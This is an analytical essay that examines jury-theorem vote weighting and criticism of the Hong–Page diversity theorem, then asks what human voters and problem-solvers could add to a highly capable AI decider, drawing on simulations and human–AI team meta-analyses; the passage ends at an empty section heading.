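We can sometimes tell from the pattern of votes that the majority is wrong, even when the voters' average competence wouldn't suggest it. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. A unanimous vote must therefore be wrong. A simple majority is right 81% of the time, while a group that follows the majority when the vote is split but reverses unanimous votes is right 82% of the time. Only someone who already understood how the voters'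 errors arise could get this small improvement. Similarly, to benefit from a public vote we would need to know in advance which decisions the AI tends to get wrong, or which votes are unusually reliable. All these examples assume we know the AI's average competence, so they don't cover doubts about it.

### Votes that tell the AI nothing new

An AI may already have the information on which people base their votes. The log-odds weight extends to this case because it is one instance of a general measure of evidence. That measure is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if option A were right than if option B were right, given everything already known. If an independent judge who is right with probability p votes for A, the weight is ln(p/(1−p)). But if the votes would be equally likely whichever option was right, given what the AI already knows,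 the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

The redundancy condition holds when the AI already has the information behind people's votes, so the votes give it no new evidence about the right decision. Suppose a town must decide whether to close a bridge, and residents know about its state only from an inspector's report, which the AI has also read. The AI predicts that the report will persuade about 70% of them to vote for closure. If 70% do, the result confirms the AI's prediction of how people react to the report but adds no evidence about the bridge. Votes from a million more people relying on the same report would add none either.

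The AI doesn't need to predict each person's vote for this to hold. Some residents may vote on a whim, but whims provide no evidence about the state of the bridge. The AI does need to interpret the report as well as possible, because if it misread a measurement, the votes could be evidence of its mistake.

The condition also fails if one resident has noticed a crack that the inspector missed. That resident's vote then carries new information, but a count of thousands of votes conveys very little of it. Telling the AI about the crack would work much better. However much private information citizens have, it is a more direct reason to ask them what they know than to give them a vote.

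Nitzan and Paroush proved something similar about human committees in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984). They consider members who always copy certain colleagues instead of using their own judgment. The best voting rule gives these followers no weight and leaves the independent members' weights unchanged. For instance, if two members of a committee of three always copy the third, a majority vote is exactly as accurate as the third member alone. They also show that, when members' skills stay the same and the committee uses the best rule, no pattern of copying can beat independent voting. They take this as an argument for secret ballots.

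Citizens can satisfy the redundancy condition without copying the AI or even knowing that it exists. The condition requires only that the AI has already taken account of whatever persuaded them. Their votes could therefore add nothing to the AI's judgment even if they were independent of one another in the practical sense, each thinking alone and voting in secret.

The AI's exact competence matters less than it might seem. If a crowd is right 90% of the time on every kind of question, a judge who is right 91% of the time should already decide alone, and a superintelligent decider could have no more authority than that. But if citizens vote independently and are each right 55% of the time, even an AI that errs once in a million decisions should be overruled when the vote goes against it by 69, and among a thousand such citizens the correct side would lead by 100 on average. Whether citizens'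 votes should count alongside a superintelligent decider's judgment therefore depends mainly on whether their errors are independent and whether they have information that it lacks.

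## What does the Hong–Page theorem prove, and how much of it survives criticism?

A vote can only choose among options that somebody has already proposed. Hong and Page studied the earlier stage, when a group searches for a good option, and their work is the main formal support for Landemore's claims about deliberation. Their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, presents a computer simulation in which randomly chosen teams outperformed teams of the best individuals, and a theorem meant to explain why. People often cite the simulation and the theorem as a single result, but they rest on different assumptions and have stood up to criticism differently.

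### The model

A problem is a set of possible solutions, called states, and a value function that scores each one. The aim is to find the state with the highest score. A solver is a rule that takes a starting state and returns one that is at least as good. All solvers share the same value function. (People who disagree about values would not always agree on what counts as an improvement.) A solver's ability is the average score of the states it returns across all starting states.

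Solvers deliberate by taking turns, with one improving the starting state as far as it can and another continuing from there, until nobody can improve the result. Landemore's three deputies did this when they went from Marseille to Paris, Grenoble and finally Caen.

The theorem also needs these assumptions:

- No solver finds the best state from every starting point.
- From every other state, at least one solver can move to a better one.
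- Everybody recognises the best state, meaning that nobody moves away from it.
- Copies of a solver add nothing, so a thousand of them working together do exactly as well as one.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a small example that meets all of them, with four states and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting state.

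| Starting state | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average score | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but starting from a, it gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then move from c to d. The three solvers together reach d from every starting state, so they score 1. Any number of copies of Solver 1 still score 3/4.

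Solver 3 is useless to a team that already has Solver 1, because it never improves a state that Solver 1 can't. Solver 2 has the same average score as Solver 3 but is very useful, because it can move on from state b, where Solver 1 gets stuck.

Romaniega mistakenly adds that no team without Solver 1 can outperform it in this example. The two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, together get from a to b and then to c, and their average score is 13/16, slightly more than Solver 1's 12/16.

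### What the theorem proves

The theorem compares two teams of equal size. We draw one at random from an unlimited supply of copies of every solver. For the other, we draw a larger pool from the same supply and keep only its best individuals. Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are sizes for the team and the pool at which the random team does better.

We can see why from the four-state example. Suppose the three solvers are equally common and we draw ten at random. About 96.5% of the time, the ten include both Solver 1 and Solver 2, and then the team always reaches d. Now suppose we draw a hundred, about 33 of which will be copies of Solver 1, and keep the ten best. All ten will be copies of Solver 1, and together they will score 3/4. With larger draws, we can make the random team as likely to win as we want.

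The random team wins because it contains nearly every solver, including the best one, while the team of the best consists of ten copies of a single solver. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson restates the result for a population of six distinct solvers. If we draw fifty at random from the six, with repeats allowed, they will probably outperform the fifty best out of 10,000 drawn the same way. She remarks that the result doesn't sound very sensible in this form, since nobody can choose fifty different people from a group of six.

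Hong and Page had described a more ordinary choice, in which an organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%, and must hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. They wrote that their paper provides conditions under which the random 20 would be better. Thompson and Romaniega both object, rightly, that the theorem has no bearing on this case. Real applicants don't come in unlimited copies, so the top 20 would be 20 different people who might cover one another's gaps.

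The result in the four-state example depends on allowing copies of the same solver. If we must pick two different solvers, the best two are Solver 1 and either of the others, which are tied. This team scores 0.875 on average, slightly better than a pair chosen at random, which scores about 0.854.

Hong and Page acknowledged that the best team contains only identical solvers because they had simplified the model to a finite number of states. They wrote that in the general version, the best performers are similar but not necessarily the same. Romaniega replies that this similarity comes from a further assumption, which places the best solvers close to the single best one. Both versions of the theorem therefore assume that the best people think alike, so any evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere.

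### The missing assumption

Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page first stated it. They had assumed that from every state except the best, some solver would move to a different state, and inferred that some solver could always find an improvement. That doesn't follow if two states have the same value, because a solver might move from one to the other without improving.

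In her counterexample, a is worth 1/3, b and c are each worth 2/3, and d is worth 1. Solver 1 moves from a to d but stays at b and c. Solver 2 moves from b to c, and Solver 3 moves from c back to b. At b and c, one of the solvers can always move, but none can reach d, so all three together do no better than Solver 1 alone.

Page answered in 2015 that her example broke a condition in his book *The Difference*, which he described as requiring that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega points out that the book instead requires that, for every solution other than the best, there are some solvers for whom it isn't a local optimum. Whether this excludes the counterexample depends on what "local optimum" means. If it means a state that a solver can't improve, then b and c are local optima for everybody, and Page is right that the example breaks the condition. If it means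 a state that a solver doesn't leave, the example meets the condition and is still a counterexample.

The economist Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would fix the problem, since shoppers who don't care whether they buy an apple or an orange still reach the cashier. Romaniega objects that such a rule would only help the group choose between b and c, when the problem is that nobody knows how to reach d. That is correct if the rule operates during the deliberation. But if we rank c just above b beforehand, Solver 3's move from c to b makes things worse, which the model forbids, so the counterexample is no longer a permitted case.

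The error was real but easy to repair, and Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) treat it this way in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. But the repair makes the theorem less impressive. We now have to assume outright that for every state short of the best, somebody can improve it, and it becomes harder to see what is left to prove.

Romaniega found a second mistake, in Hong and Page's reason for assuming a single best solver. They wrote that there must be one if no two states have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. But suppose four states are worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver can only move from the third state to the fourth, and another can only move from either of the first two states to the third. Both average 0.625. The best team then contains copies of both, which together always reach the fourth state, so no other team can outperform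 it.

This example shows how fragile the result is, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which explicitly assumes a single best solver. If the third state is worth 0.51 instead of 0.5, the second solver is ahead by less than 0.01. The team of the best solvers then consists entirely of copies of that solver, and the team's score drops from 1 to about 0.63.

### Does the conclusion only restate the premises?

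Thompson calls the corrected theorem trivial. Romaniega agrees and gives a proof that needs no probability. The solvers never make a state worse, and somebody can improve any state except the best, so together they must eventually reach the best state. By assumption, the best individual can't always reach it, so the whole group does better. In Romaniega's view, the random draws and the copies only add complexity to this argument. He says that calling the theorem a mathematical truth, as Page does, is like calling "if p and q, then p and q" a mathematical truth.

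The charge seems to me mostly fair, although the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion. Few people could guess from the jury theorem's premises that a thousand voters, each with a competence of 0.55, would be right 99.9% of the time, but anyone who sees the premises of Hong and Page's theorem written out in full can see its conclusion too. The theorem's truth therefore gives us almost no reason to believe that varied teams do better in practice, unless we also know that its premises are true of those teams.

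Popular statements of the theorem omit some of its premises. Page's book lists four conditions, and Landemore follows it. The problem must be hard, the solvers must be reasonably smart, they must get stuck in different places, and there must be plenty of them. Neither mentions the premise that extra copies of the same solver add nothing. Landemore has written that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins", but the model assumes that a bunch of Einsteins does no better than one. In reality, several Einsteins could divide up the work, and a single Einstein might do better with an extra hour.

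The condition that solvers be smart is also weaker than it sounds. Page's formal version requires only that we can list the states where each solver gets stuck. Romaniega notes that a solver who answered every question with the worst possible state would meet this condition, because the list would have just one entry.

The assumption that keeps bad solvers out is that nobody ever makes a state worse. Landemore relies on something like it when she argues that one more uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome" and can at most delay it. That is true in the model, where everybody can tell a better state from a worse one and never moves to the worse one, but people in a real meeting can talk each other out of a good plan.

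Romaniega built a reversed theorem to show how much depends on this. He allows deliberation to end in deadlock. If one person changes the proposal and the next changes it back, the group stops and keeps what it had. He then compares an able group with a diverse one. In the able group, nobody ever makes a state worse, but for any state there may be only one person who can improve it. In the diverse group, many people can improve almost any state, but one person makes one state worse. The able group always reaches the best state. The diverse group sometimes deadlocks, so it does worse on average, and "ability trumps diversity".

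This result depends on its assumptions as much as the original does. If the diverse group remembered the best proposal so far, one bad suggestion would do it little harm. The able group still needs some diversity, since for every state, some member must be able to improve it. Romaniega uses his theorem to argue that anyone who draws political conclusions from the framework has to explain why Hong and Page's assumptions are more believable than his. He does not claim that the theorem shows anything about society.

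He also finds a contradiction in Landemore's position. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, a large enough random group always finds the best state and agrees on it unanimously, yet Landemore says deliberation rarely produces unanimity. If she replies that the model is an idealisation, as she says of her own model of democracy, she can't also cite the theorem as proof that real deliberation works well, because the same assumptions produce both the good results and the unanimity.

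### Yes-or-no decisions

The economist John Weymark has shown that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold when there are only two options. Suppose a town must vote yes or no on a new bridge, and yes is the better answer. Every solver who starts at yes stays there. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, so every solver who starts at no must get stuck there. But the theorem also assumes that at least one solver can move the group from no to yes.

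The assumptions can hold with three options. For example, one solver might reach the best option from the middling one but not from the worst, while another might reach it from the worst but not from the middling one.

Landemore can accept Weymark's result without giving up her argument, because she applies Hong and Page to deliberation and uses other results for the vote. A town that is still deciding what to do about its river crossing has many options. But the theorem can't support deliberation about a question already framed as yes or no, as in a jury trial or most referendums.

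### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation does not depend on the theorem. Solvers search for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Each solver consists of three different step lengths in a fixed order. In one version the lengths range from 1 to 12, which gives 1,320 possible solvers, and in another they range from 1 to 20, which gives 6,840.

A solver with steps of 4, 12 and 5 that starts at point 112 first checks point 116 and moves there if it is higher. From wherever it then is, it checks the point 12 places ahead in the same way, then the one 5 places ahead, then goes back to 4. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher point. Its score is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can get any higher.

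Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with steps of up to 12 on 1,000 random landscapes. The nine individually best solvers reached an average height of 92.53 as a team, while nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won on 97.6% of the landscapes. Thompson also reproduced Hong and Page's result, using steps of up to 20 and teams of ten.

No solver appears twice on these teams, so the simulation does compare the top few with a random few, as in the example of the job applicants. But the best solvers are still nearly copies of one another. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues report, the nine best solvers all had steps of both 4 and 12, and they used just three sets of numbers in different orders. Together they had only five different step lengths. Nine random solvers have about eleven of the twelve possible lengths on average, so they have many more ways to escape from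 a point where the best solvers get stuck.

This supports Page's claim that the best individuals tend to be similar, which the theorem only assumes. But the simulation breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, so it is not an example of the theorem. On a random landscape, about one point in twelve is at least as high as all of the next twelve points. No solver can improve on such a point, so all 1,320 solvers together would often stop short of the highest point.

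### Randomness or diversity

Thompson argues that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, not diversity, and that computer scientists have long used randomness to improve algorithms. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by counting the positions in which their numbers differ, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as two solvers can be. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on this measure and found that they did worse than the typical random team. She also points out that we could call the same measure "hostility" and conclude that teams should consist of people who can't stand each other.

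Her criticism of the measure is convincing, but there is a better one. In an example from her simulation, the ten best solvers have 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, and the ten random solvers have 19. Hong and Page's measure shows little of this difference, with scores of 120 for the best team and 131 for the random one. A team can even get the maximum score of 135 with only ten step lengths, by using the same ten numbers in every position.

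Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams. They report that a 2019 paper by the philosopher Daniel Singer also showed that diverse groups outperform random ones on some measures. So random teams do well in the simulation because they happen to have many different ways of searching, and teams chosen for that variety do better still. That answers Thompson's objection, but it is awkward for Landemore, who would rather include everyone than pick a team for its variety.

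### When the best performers win

The "best" solvers in the simulation are best only on one landscape. Steps of 4 and 12 appeared in every top solver on one landscape and in no top solver on the next two. Grim and colleagues say it would be more accurate to call these solvers lucky. An expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's, but a solver's success on one random landscape does not predict its success on another.

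To model experts, they made the landscapes smoother by setting random heights only at some points and drawing straight lines between them. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. On smoother landscapes, nearby solutions have similar values, as they often do in real problems. For example, if three street lamps help, four probably will too.

Solvers who did well on one smooth landscape now tended to do well on others. The best ones nearly always combined a step of 1, to climb the slope they were on, with a step of 12, to jump across valleys. Above a smoothing factor of about 4, the team of the best outperformed the random team, but the gap was small. At a smoothing factor of 6, the team of the best averaged 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

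The result is sensitive to other settings as well:

- **More ways to search.** At a smoothing factor of 8, the random team wins again if steps can be as long as 24. Roughly speaking, random teams win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor.
- **How the team works.** Hong and Page reported that it made no difference whether solvers took turns or all made suggestions at once, with the group adopting the best. Grim and colleagues found that the second method strongly favours random teams.
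- **Team size and membership.** Larger teams favour random members and smaller ones favour the best. In many cases, a mixture of the two did better than either.

Lukas Wallrich (2022) replicated both studies in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*. He concluded that the limits Grim and colleagues had found were less severe than they suggested, and that diversity still beats ability overall in this kind of model. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also based on a replication, is more critical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

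These verdicts are compatible. Wallrich's is about how often random teams win across the settings people have tried. But nobody knows which settings resemble politics, so we can't treat the share that random teams win as the probability that a citizens' assembly would outperform a panel of experts. In the debate over epistocracy, Berger, Singer and colleagues argue in *Diversität und Demokratie* that since the model's best performers aren't experts, a random team's victory over them doesn't show that citizens would outperform experts.

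The experimental evidence from people is thin. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the same participants did two tasks. The diverse group did better at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but not at an abstract statistical problem. Estimating marbles is closer to averaging guesses than to searching for solutions, so the positive result isn't a direct test of Hong and Page's model.

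### What remains

Grim and colleagues think their results leave one claim intact, that diversity *can* trump ability. The four-state example establishes this, since Solvers 2 and 3 outperform Solver 1. The simulation shows that it can also happen without unlimited copies, on problems where even the whole population can't always find the best answer.

For this to happen in a real group, the most able people must tend to get stuck in the same places, and others must know ways forward from there. The group must also agree on what counts as an improvement and recognise one when somebody proposes it. These conditions are plausible for some political problems. In Wooster Square, the police had run out of ideas and everybody wanted the muggings to stop. But we can't learn how common such problems are from a mathematical proof or a simulation on random landscapes.

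Hong and Page also assume that no solver always finds the best state, so even the most able member leaves something for the others to improve. A solver who fails from only one starting point still meets this assumption.

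## What happens to the Hong–Page theorem when one solver is nearly perfect?

Suppose an AI joins the three people in Romaniega's four-state example. From a or c it goes straight to d, the best state, but it gets stuck at b.

| Starting state | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b | d |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c | d |
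| d | 1 | d | d | d | d |
| Average score | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 7/8 |

The AI is easily the best individual, but the three people together still score 1, because Solver 2 can move from b to c and Solver 1 can move from c to d. These four solvers satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so a large enough random team outperforms any number of copies of the AI.

A team could still beat even a nearly perfect AI. If there were a million states and the AI got stuck at just one, its average score would be almost 1, but a team that always reached the best state would score higher. The theorem establishes which side scores higher, but not by how much.

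The people stay ahead because the theorem assumes that, for every state except the best, at least one person can improve on it. In this example, that means the three people together always reach the best state. This assumption is unrealistic for a real town council, and making the AI more capable does not test it.

The "somebody" may also be the AI. Suppose Solver 1 can no longer get from c to d. The people then get stuck at c and average 13/16, slightly less than the AI's 14/16. The theorem's assumptions still hold for all four solvers, because the AI can move from c to d. Together they always reach d, since Solver 2 moves from b to c and the AI moves from there to d. So the theorem can hold even when the people would do worse than the AI on their own. In that case it supports a team that includes the AI and gives no reason to let the people decide without it.

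### An AI that never fails

If the AI can also get from b to d, it scores 1. This breaks the assumption that no solver always finds the best state, so the theorem no longer applies. No team can score more than 1, so the people can at best match the AI.

Landemore considers this a weak assumption. In a passage Romaniega quotes, she says it only requires the problem to be difficult enough, since we don't need a group for easy ones. But in this model, a problem's difficulty depends on who is available to solve it, so one solver who never fails makes the problem easy, however hard everyone else finds it. We can safely assume that most political problems are difficult when all the candidates are human, but if they include a superintelligent decider, we would have to show this for each kind of problem.

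### When nobody can get past b

Now suppose the AI gets stuck at b, as in the table, and Solver 2 does too. The people score only 3/4. If the AI works first and the people continue from where it stops, the score remains 7/8, because the AI stops at either d or b and nobody can improve on those.

If the people work first, they make the result worse. Starting from a, Solver 1 improves the state by moving to b, but the AI then gets stuck there. Alone, the AI would have gone from a to d. The score falls from 7/8 to 3/4, even though no solver ever moves to a worse state. Romaniega writes that, under the theorem's assumptions, adding a solver to the best one doesn't worsen the situation. That is true if the best solver goes first, but it can be false otherwise. Something similar happens in committees that agree early on a modest improvement and then discuss only changes to it.

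The team can avoid this by working in rounds. In each round, everyone starts from the same state and the group adopts the best result. The AI's answer is then always one of the options, so the group never does worse than the AI alone, provided the group can tell which answer is best.

In Hong and Page's simulation, a very able solver could leave people with nothing to add. Each solver searches for the highest point on a circle using three step lengths, which range from 1 to 12 in one version. An AI with all twelve step lengths would still get stuck at any point at least as high as the next twelve. The 1,320 possible solvers could not improve on its answer, even together, because the AI would already have tried every step they could take, but one person with a step of 13 could sometimes find a higher point.

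### When somebody prefers the worse answer

Suppose instead that Solver 3 mistakenly ranks c above d, and the other solvers are as in the table. Whenever the group reaches d, Solver 3 moves it back to c, and then the AI or Solver 1 returns it to d. A team in Hong and Page's model stops only when no member would move it, so this team never stops.

We can get a result by borrowing the deadlock rule from Romaniega's reversed theorem, under which the group keeps what it had whenever one member undoes another's change. The AI goes first and the others follow in order. If only Solver 3 joins the AI, then from c the AI proposes d, Solver 3 goes back to c, and the group stays at c. The pair averages 13/16, less than the AI's 14/16 alone.

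If all three people join, Solver 2 now moves the group from b to c, which raises its score from b by 1/4. Solver 3 still lowers the group's score by 1/4 when the group starts from c. The two effects cancel out, and the group scores 7/8, the same as the AI alone. Without Solver 3, the group would score 1.

The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If the AI does, the full group always ends at d. If Solver 3 does, the group always ends at c and scores 3/4. A majority of voters who shared Solver 3's mistake would have the same effect.

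### The most that people can add

No team can score more than 1, so people can never add more than the AI's average shortfall from the best possible score. If the AI averages S, then for any group that includes it:

gain = (group's average score) − S ≤ 1 − S

The AI in the table averages 7/8 of the maximum value, so people can add at most 1/8 of it. This gap is the proportion of starting points from which the AI misses the maximum (1/4) multiplied by its average shortfall from those points (1/2). If an AI missed the maximum from one starting point in a thousand, and still got 90% of the maximum value there, people could add at most 0.0001 of it.

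This upper limit holds even if people make mistakes. But the group is guaranteed to do at least as well as the AI only if nobody moves it to a worse answer and it keeps the AI's answer for comparison. An AI that averages 0.999 leaves at most 0.001 to gain. If people talked the group out of the best answer and into one worth 0.8 once in a hundred decisions, the group would lose an average of 0.002 per decision.

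A small average shortfall can still matter a lot if it falls on a few momentous decisions. Landemore makes a similar argument against epistocracy. Over time, she says, a government that excludes people will probably face an issue on which it needs their views, and even if the probability is low, the expected loss might be huge. Romaniega answers that the same uncertainty applies to the people we include, some of whom may obstruct the best solution. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how good the decider is. If we weight decisions by their stakes, the expected loss from excluding people still can't exceed the AI's expected shortfall. Improving the AI shrinks that shortfall without reducing people's potential to do harm.

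### Why copies and random draws stop mattering

Hong and Page needed to assume random draws and unlimited copies of solvers to compare two teams of equal size. We don't need those assumptions to compare an AI with the same AI plus some people, because we aren't drawing a team.

Romaniega's simpler version of the theorem, which has no copies, fits this comparison. It may be trivial, but it makes clear that the factual question is whether anybody can improve on the AI's answer when that answer falls short.

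The AI may need help from very few people. The AI in the table needs only Solver 2 to reach d every time. Solvers 1 and 3 add nothing, and if we knew that the AI got stuck at b, we could invite Solver 2 alone. Landemore would reply that we can't know beforehand whose help we will need. This is a good reason to let everybody make suggestions, but it doesn't follow that everybody should have an equal vote on which suggestion to adopt.

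### Blind spots that people can fill

People can improve on the AI's decisions only if the AI misses the best answer from some starting points, people can find a better answer in some of those cases, and they recognise a better answer when somebody shows it to them.

In Hong and Page's model, a solver has a blind spot only when it fails to consider a better option. Every solver sees the true value of any state it considers, and the AI in the table never considers moving from b to c. A machine that could consider far more options than any person would rarely fail in this way. It might instead lack information, such as the existence of the high-voltage system under the bridge in Wooster Square, but the model doesn't cover missing facts.

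Hong and Page also gave all their solvers the same number of steps, so none had a larger repertoire. Duijf reports in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that Genta (2024) found Hong and Page's results are not robust when solvers have repertoires of different sizes. A person and a superintelligent decider would differ in this way.

Hong and Page's best performers weren't experts, because their success was tied to a single landscape. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes, skill carried over most from one landscape to another at roughly the smoothness at which random teams lost their advantage. A superintelligent decider judges well in most fields by definition, so its success would carry over from one problem to the next.

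Other simulations suggest when a single able solver beats a crowd. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, solvers choose between two options, such as two patches of food, by checking cues like smell and colour. Each solver goes by the first cue on which the options differ. Informed solvers check the most reliable cues first, and the others check them in random order. The groups decide by majority. (Informed solvers all choose alike, so a group of them is exactly as accurate as one.)

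When some cues were much more reliable than others, a group of 100 solvers who checked the cues in random order was still far less accurate than one informed solver. When the cues were similarly reliable, random-order groups of more than four did better than the informed solver because together their members looked at more of the cues. That advantage depends on the informed solver stopping at the first useful cue. A capable AI could weigh all the cues, so the crowd would have no evidence that the AI had not already used.

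The most favourable result for people comes from Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), as Duijf reports it. In their simulations, diverse groups generally outperformed experts on complex problems with several parts that required an efficient division of labour. People divide such work partly because nobody can attend to all of it. An AI that could attend to every part would need less help, although it might still get one part wrong.

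### Getting the better answer across

A person who sees what the AI has missed still has to make others understand it. Hong and Page acknowledged that their model ignores communication, and that solvers who see a problem differently may have trouble understanding one another's solutions. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) added misunderstandings to the simulation and compared nine random solvers with the nine best performers, using steps of up to 20.

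In one version, misunderstandings grow with the difference between two solvers. If one has steps of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has steps of 10, 1 and 7, their steps differ by 9, 1 and 4. The error is half the total, or 7, so when the first solver reports a peak at point 2, the second takes this to mean point 9 and starts from there. Random solvers differ more from one another than the best performers do, so they misunderstand one another more. When solvers took turns under this rule, the random teams did significantly worse than the best performers at every level of landscape smoothness. Working in rounds reduced the damage, because the group made only one error per round instead of one at every handover.

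Hankins and colleagues call this a worst case for diverse teams and conclude that miscommunication doesn't undermine the finding that diversity can help. When solvers took turns, some kinds of random error even improved the random teams' results relative to the best performers', although the researchers found no obvious mechanism. One kind is hard to accept as a model of misunderstanding because it is more like restarting the search somewhere else. It draws the location the next solver receives from an exponential distribution whose average is the true location, so when a solver reports point 1,000, the next solver will more often than not start more than 500 places away.

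An AI and a person might differ more than any two people do. If Solver 2 suggested c and the AI took this to mean b, the AI would stay stuck. But a very capable AI might understand people's suggestions better than other people do, while people might struggle to follow its proposals. The AI needs to understand people to use their suggestions, but people need to understand the AI only if they are to vote on its proposals.

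*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people who build on one another's solutions in turn with people who work separately and then pick the best result. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity. In the four-state example, the AI and the three people score 1 if they take turns, but 15/16 if they work separately, because the best answer any of them reaches alone from b is c. If only Solver 1 joins the AI, taking turns can lower the score to 3/4, while working separately keeps it at 7/8.

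Picking the best result requires good judgment. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on how firms choose new practices, separates variety among searchers from variety among options. Varied searchers can make up for a lack of individual ability because they try more things, but varied options make the ability to evaluate more valuable, since it wouldn't matter who chose if all the options were equally good. So if a government invites ideas from everybody, it becomes more important to have someone who can choose well among them, and the AI might be the one who can.

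*The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, concludes that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Politics may have many such problems. Romaniega points out that nobody can observe the Hong–Page model's value function. For example, he asks how we could determine the value of charging an innocent person with one combination of crimes instead of another.

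### Which political problems qualify

For people to add to an AI's search, the problem must first have many possible solutions. Duijf distinguishes searches among thousands of options from choices among a few, such as whether to approve a drug. When he ran a version of Hong and Page's simulation with only ten options, diverse teams did exactly as well as teams of experts. An AI could examine all ten, so people could not find one it had missed, though it might misjudge them. The same is true when a central bank chooses among a few interest rates.

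Redesigning a city's bus network is a better candidate. It has a huge number of possible routes and timetables, and the AI might overlook a good one. A passenger could suggest it, and a trial would show everybody whether journeys got shorter. The Wooster Square lamps are similar, since the city could put them up quickly and see whether the muggings stopped.

Pension reform also has many possible solutions, but its effects take decades to appear, so citizens might well reject the better of two plans, as Solver 3 rejects d. On taxation, people who care most about equality and people who care most about growth will rank proposals differently even if they agree on every consequence, so they don't share the value function that the model requires.

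The three conditions are also hard to meet together. The problems that a very capable AI still gets wrong are likely to be difficult, and people often can't tell good answers to difficult problems from bad ones. The exceptions are problems that the AI gets wrong for a reason that doesn't affect people, and whose solutions people can easily test and, if necessary, reverse. Many problems in local government are like this, but far fewer in national legislation are, and Landemore's argument is meant to cover both.

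## Do people still add anything to a machine that is better than they are?

When the answers to a task can be checked, researchers can measure what people add to an AI by scoring the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. An AI can help a person a great deal without the pair beating the AI. If the pair doesn't beat both the person and the AI, a superintelligent decider might as well work alone.

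### People who can overrule a better machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

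On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). The pair scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better.

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people advised by the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people advised by the AI 90%. The AI's advice could raise people's accuracy on the birds only because they could tell, at least some of the time, when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. If so, people lose the ability to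 correct an AI at about the point where it becomes better than they are.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the results mostly concern people who can overrule a machine. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed list of options. On open-ended tasks, such as writing or making images, pairs beat the better partner by 0.19, but there were so few studies that the true figure could be zero. Telling people how confident the AI was or why it chose its answer had no detectable effect on whether the pair beat the better partner.

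*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and its October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

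The second figure is less reliable than the size of the project suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest AI systems are probably missing. Still, in two largely separate bodies of evidence, people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

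### Pooling separate answers

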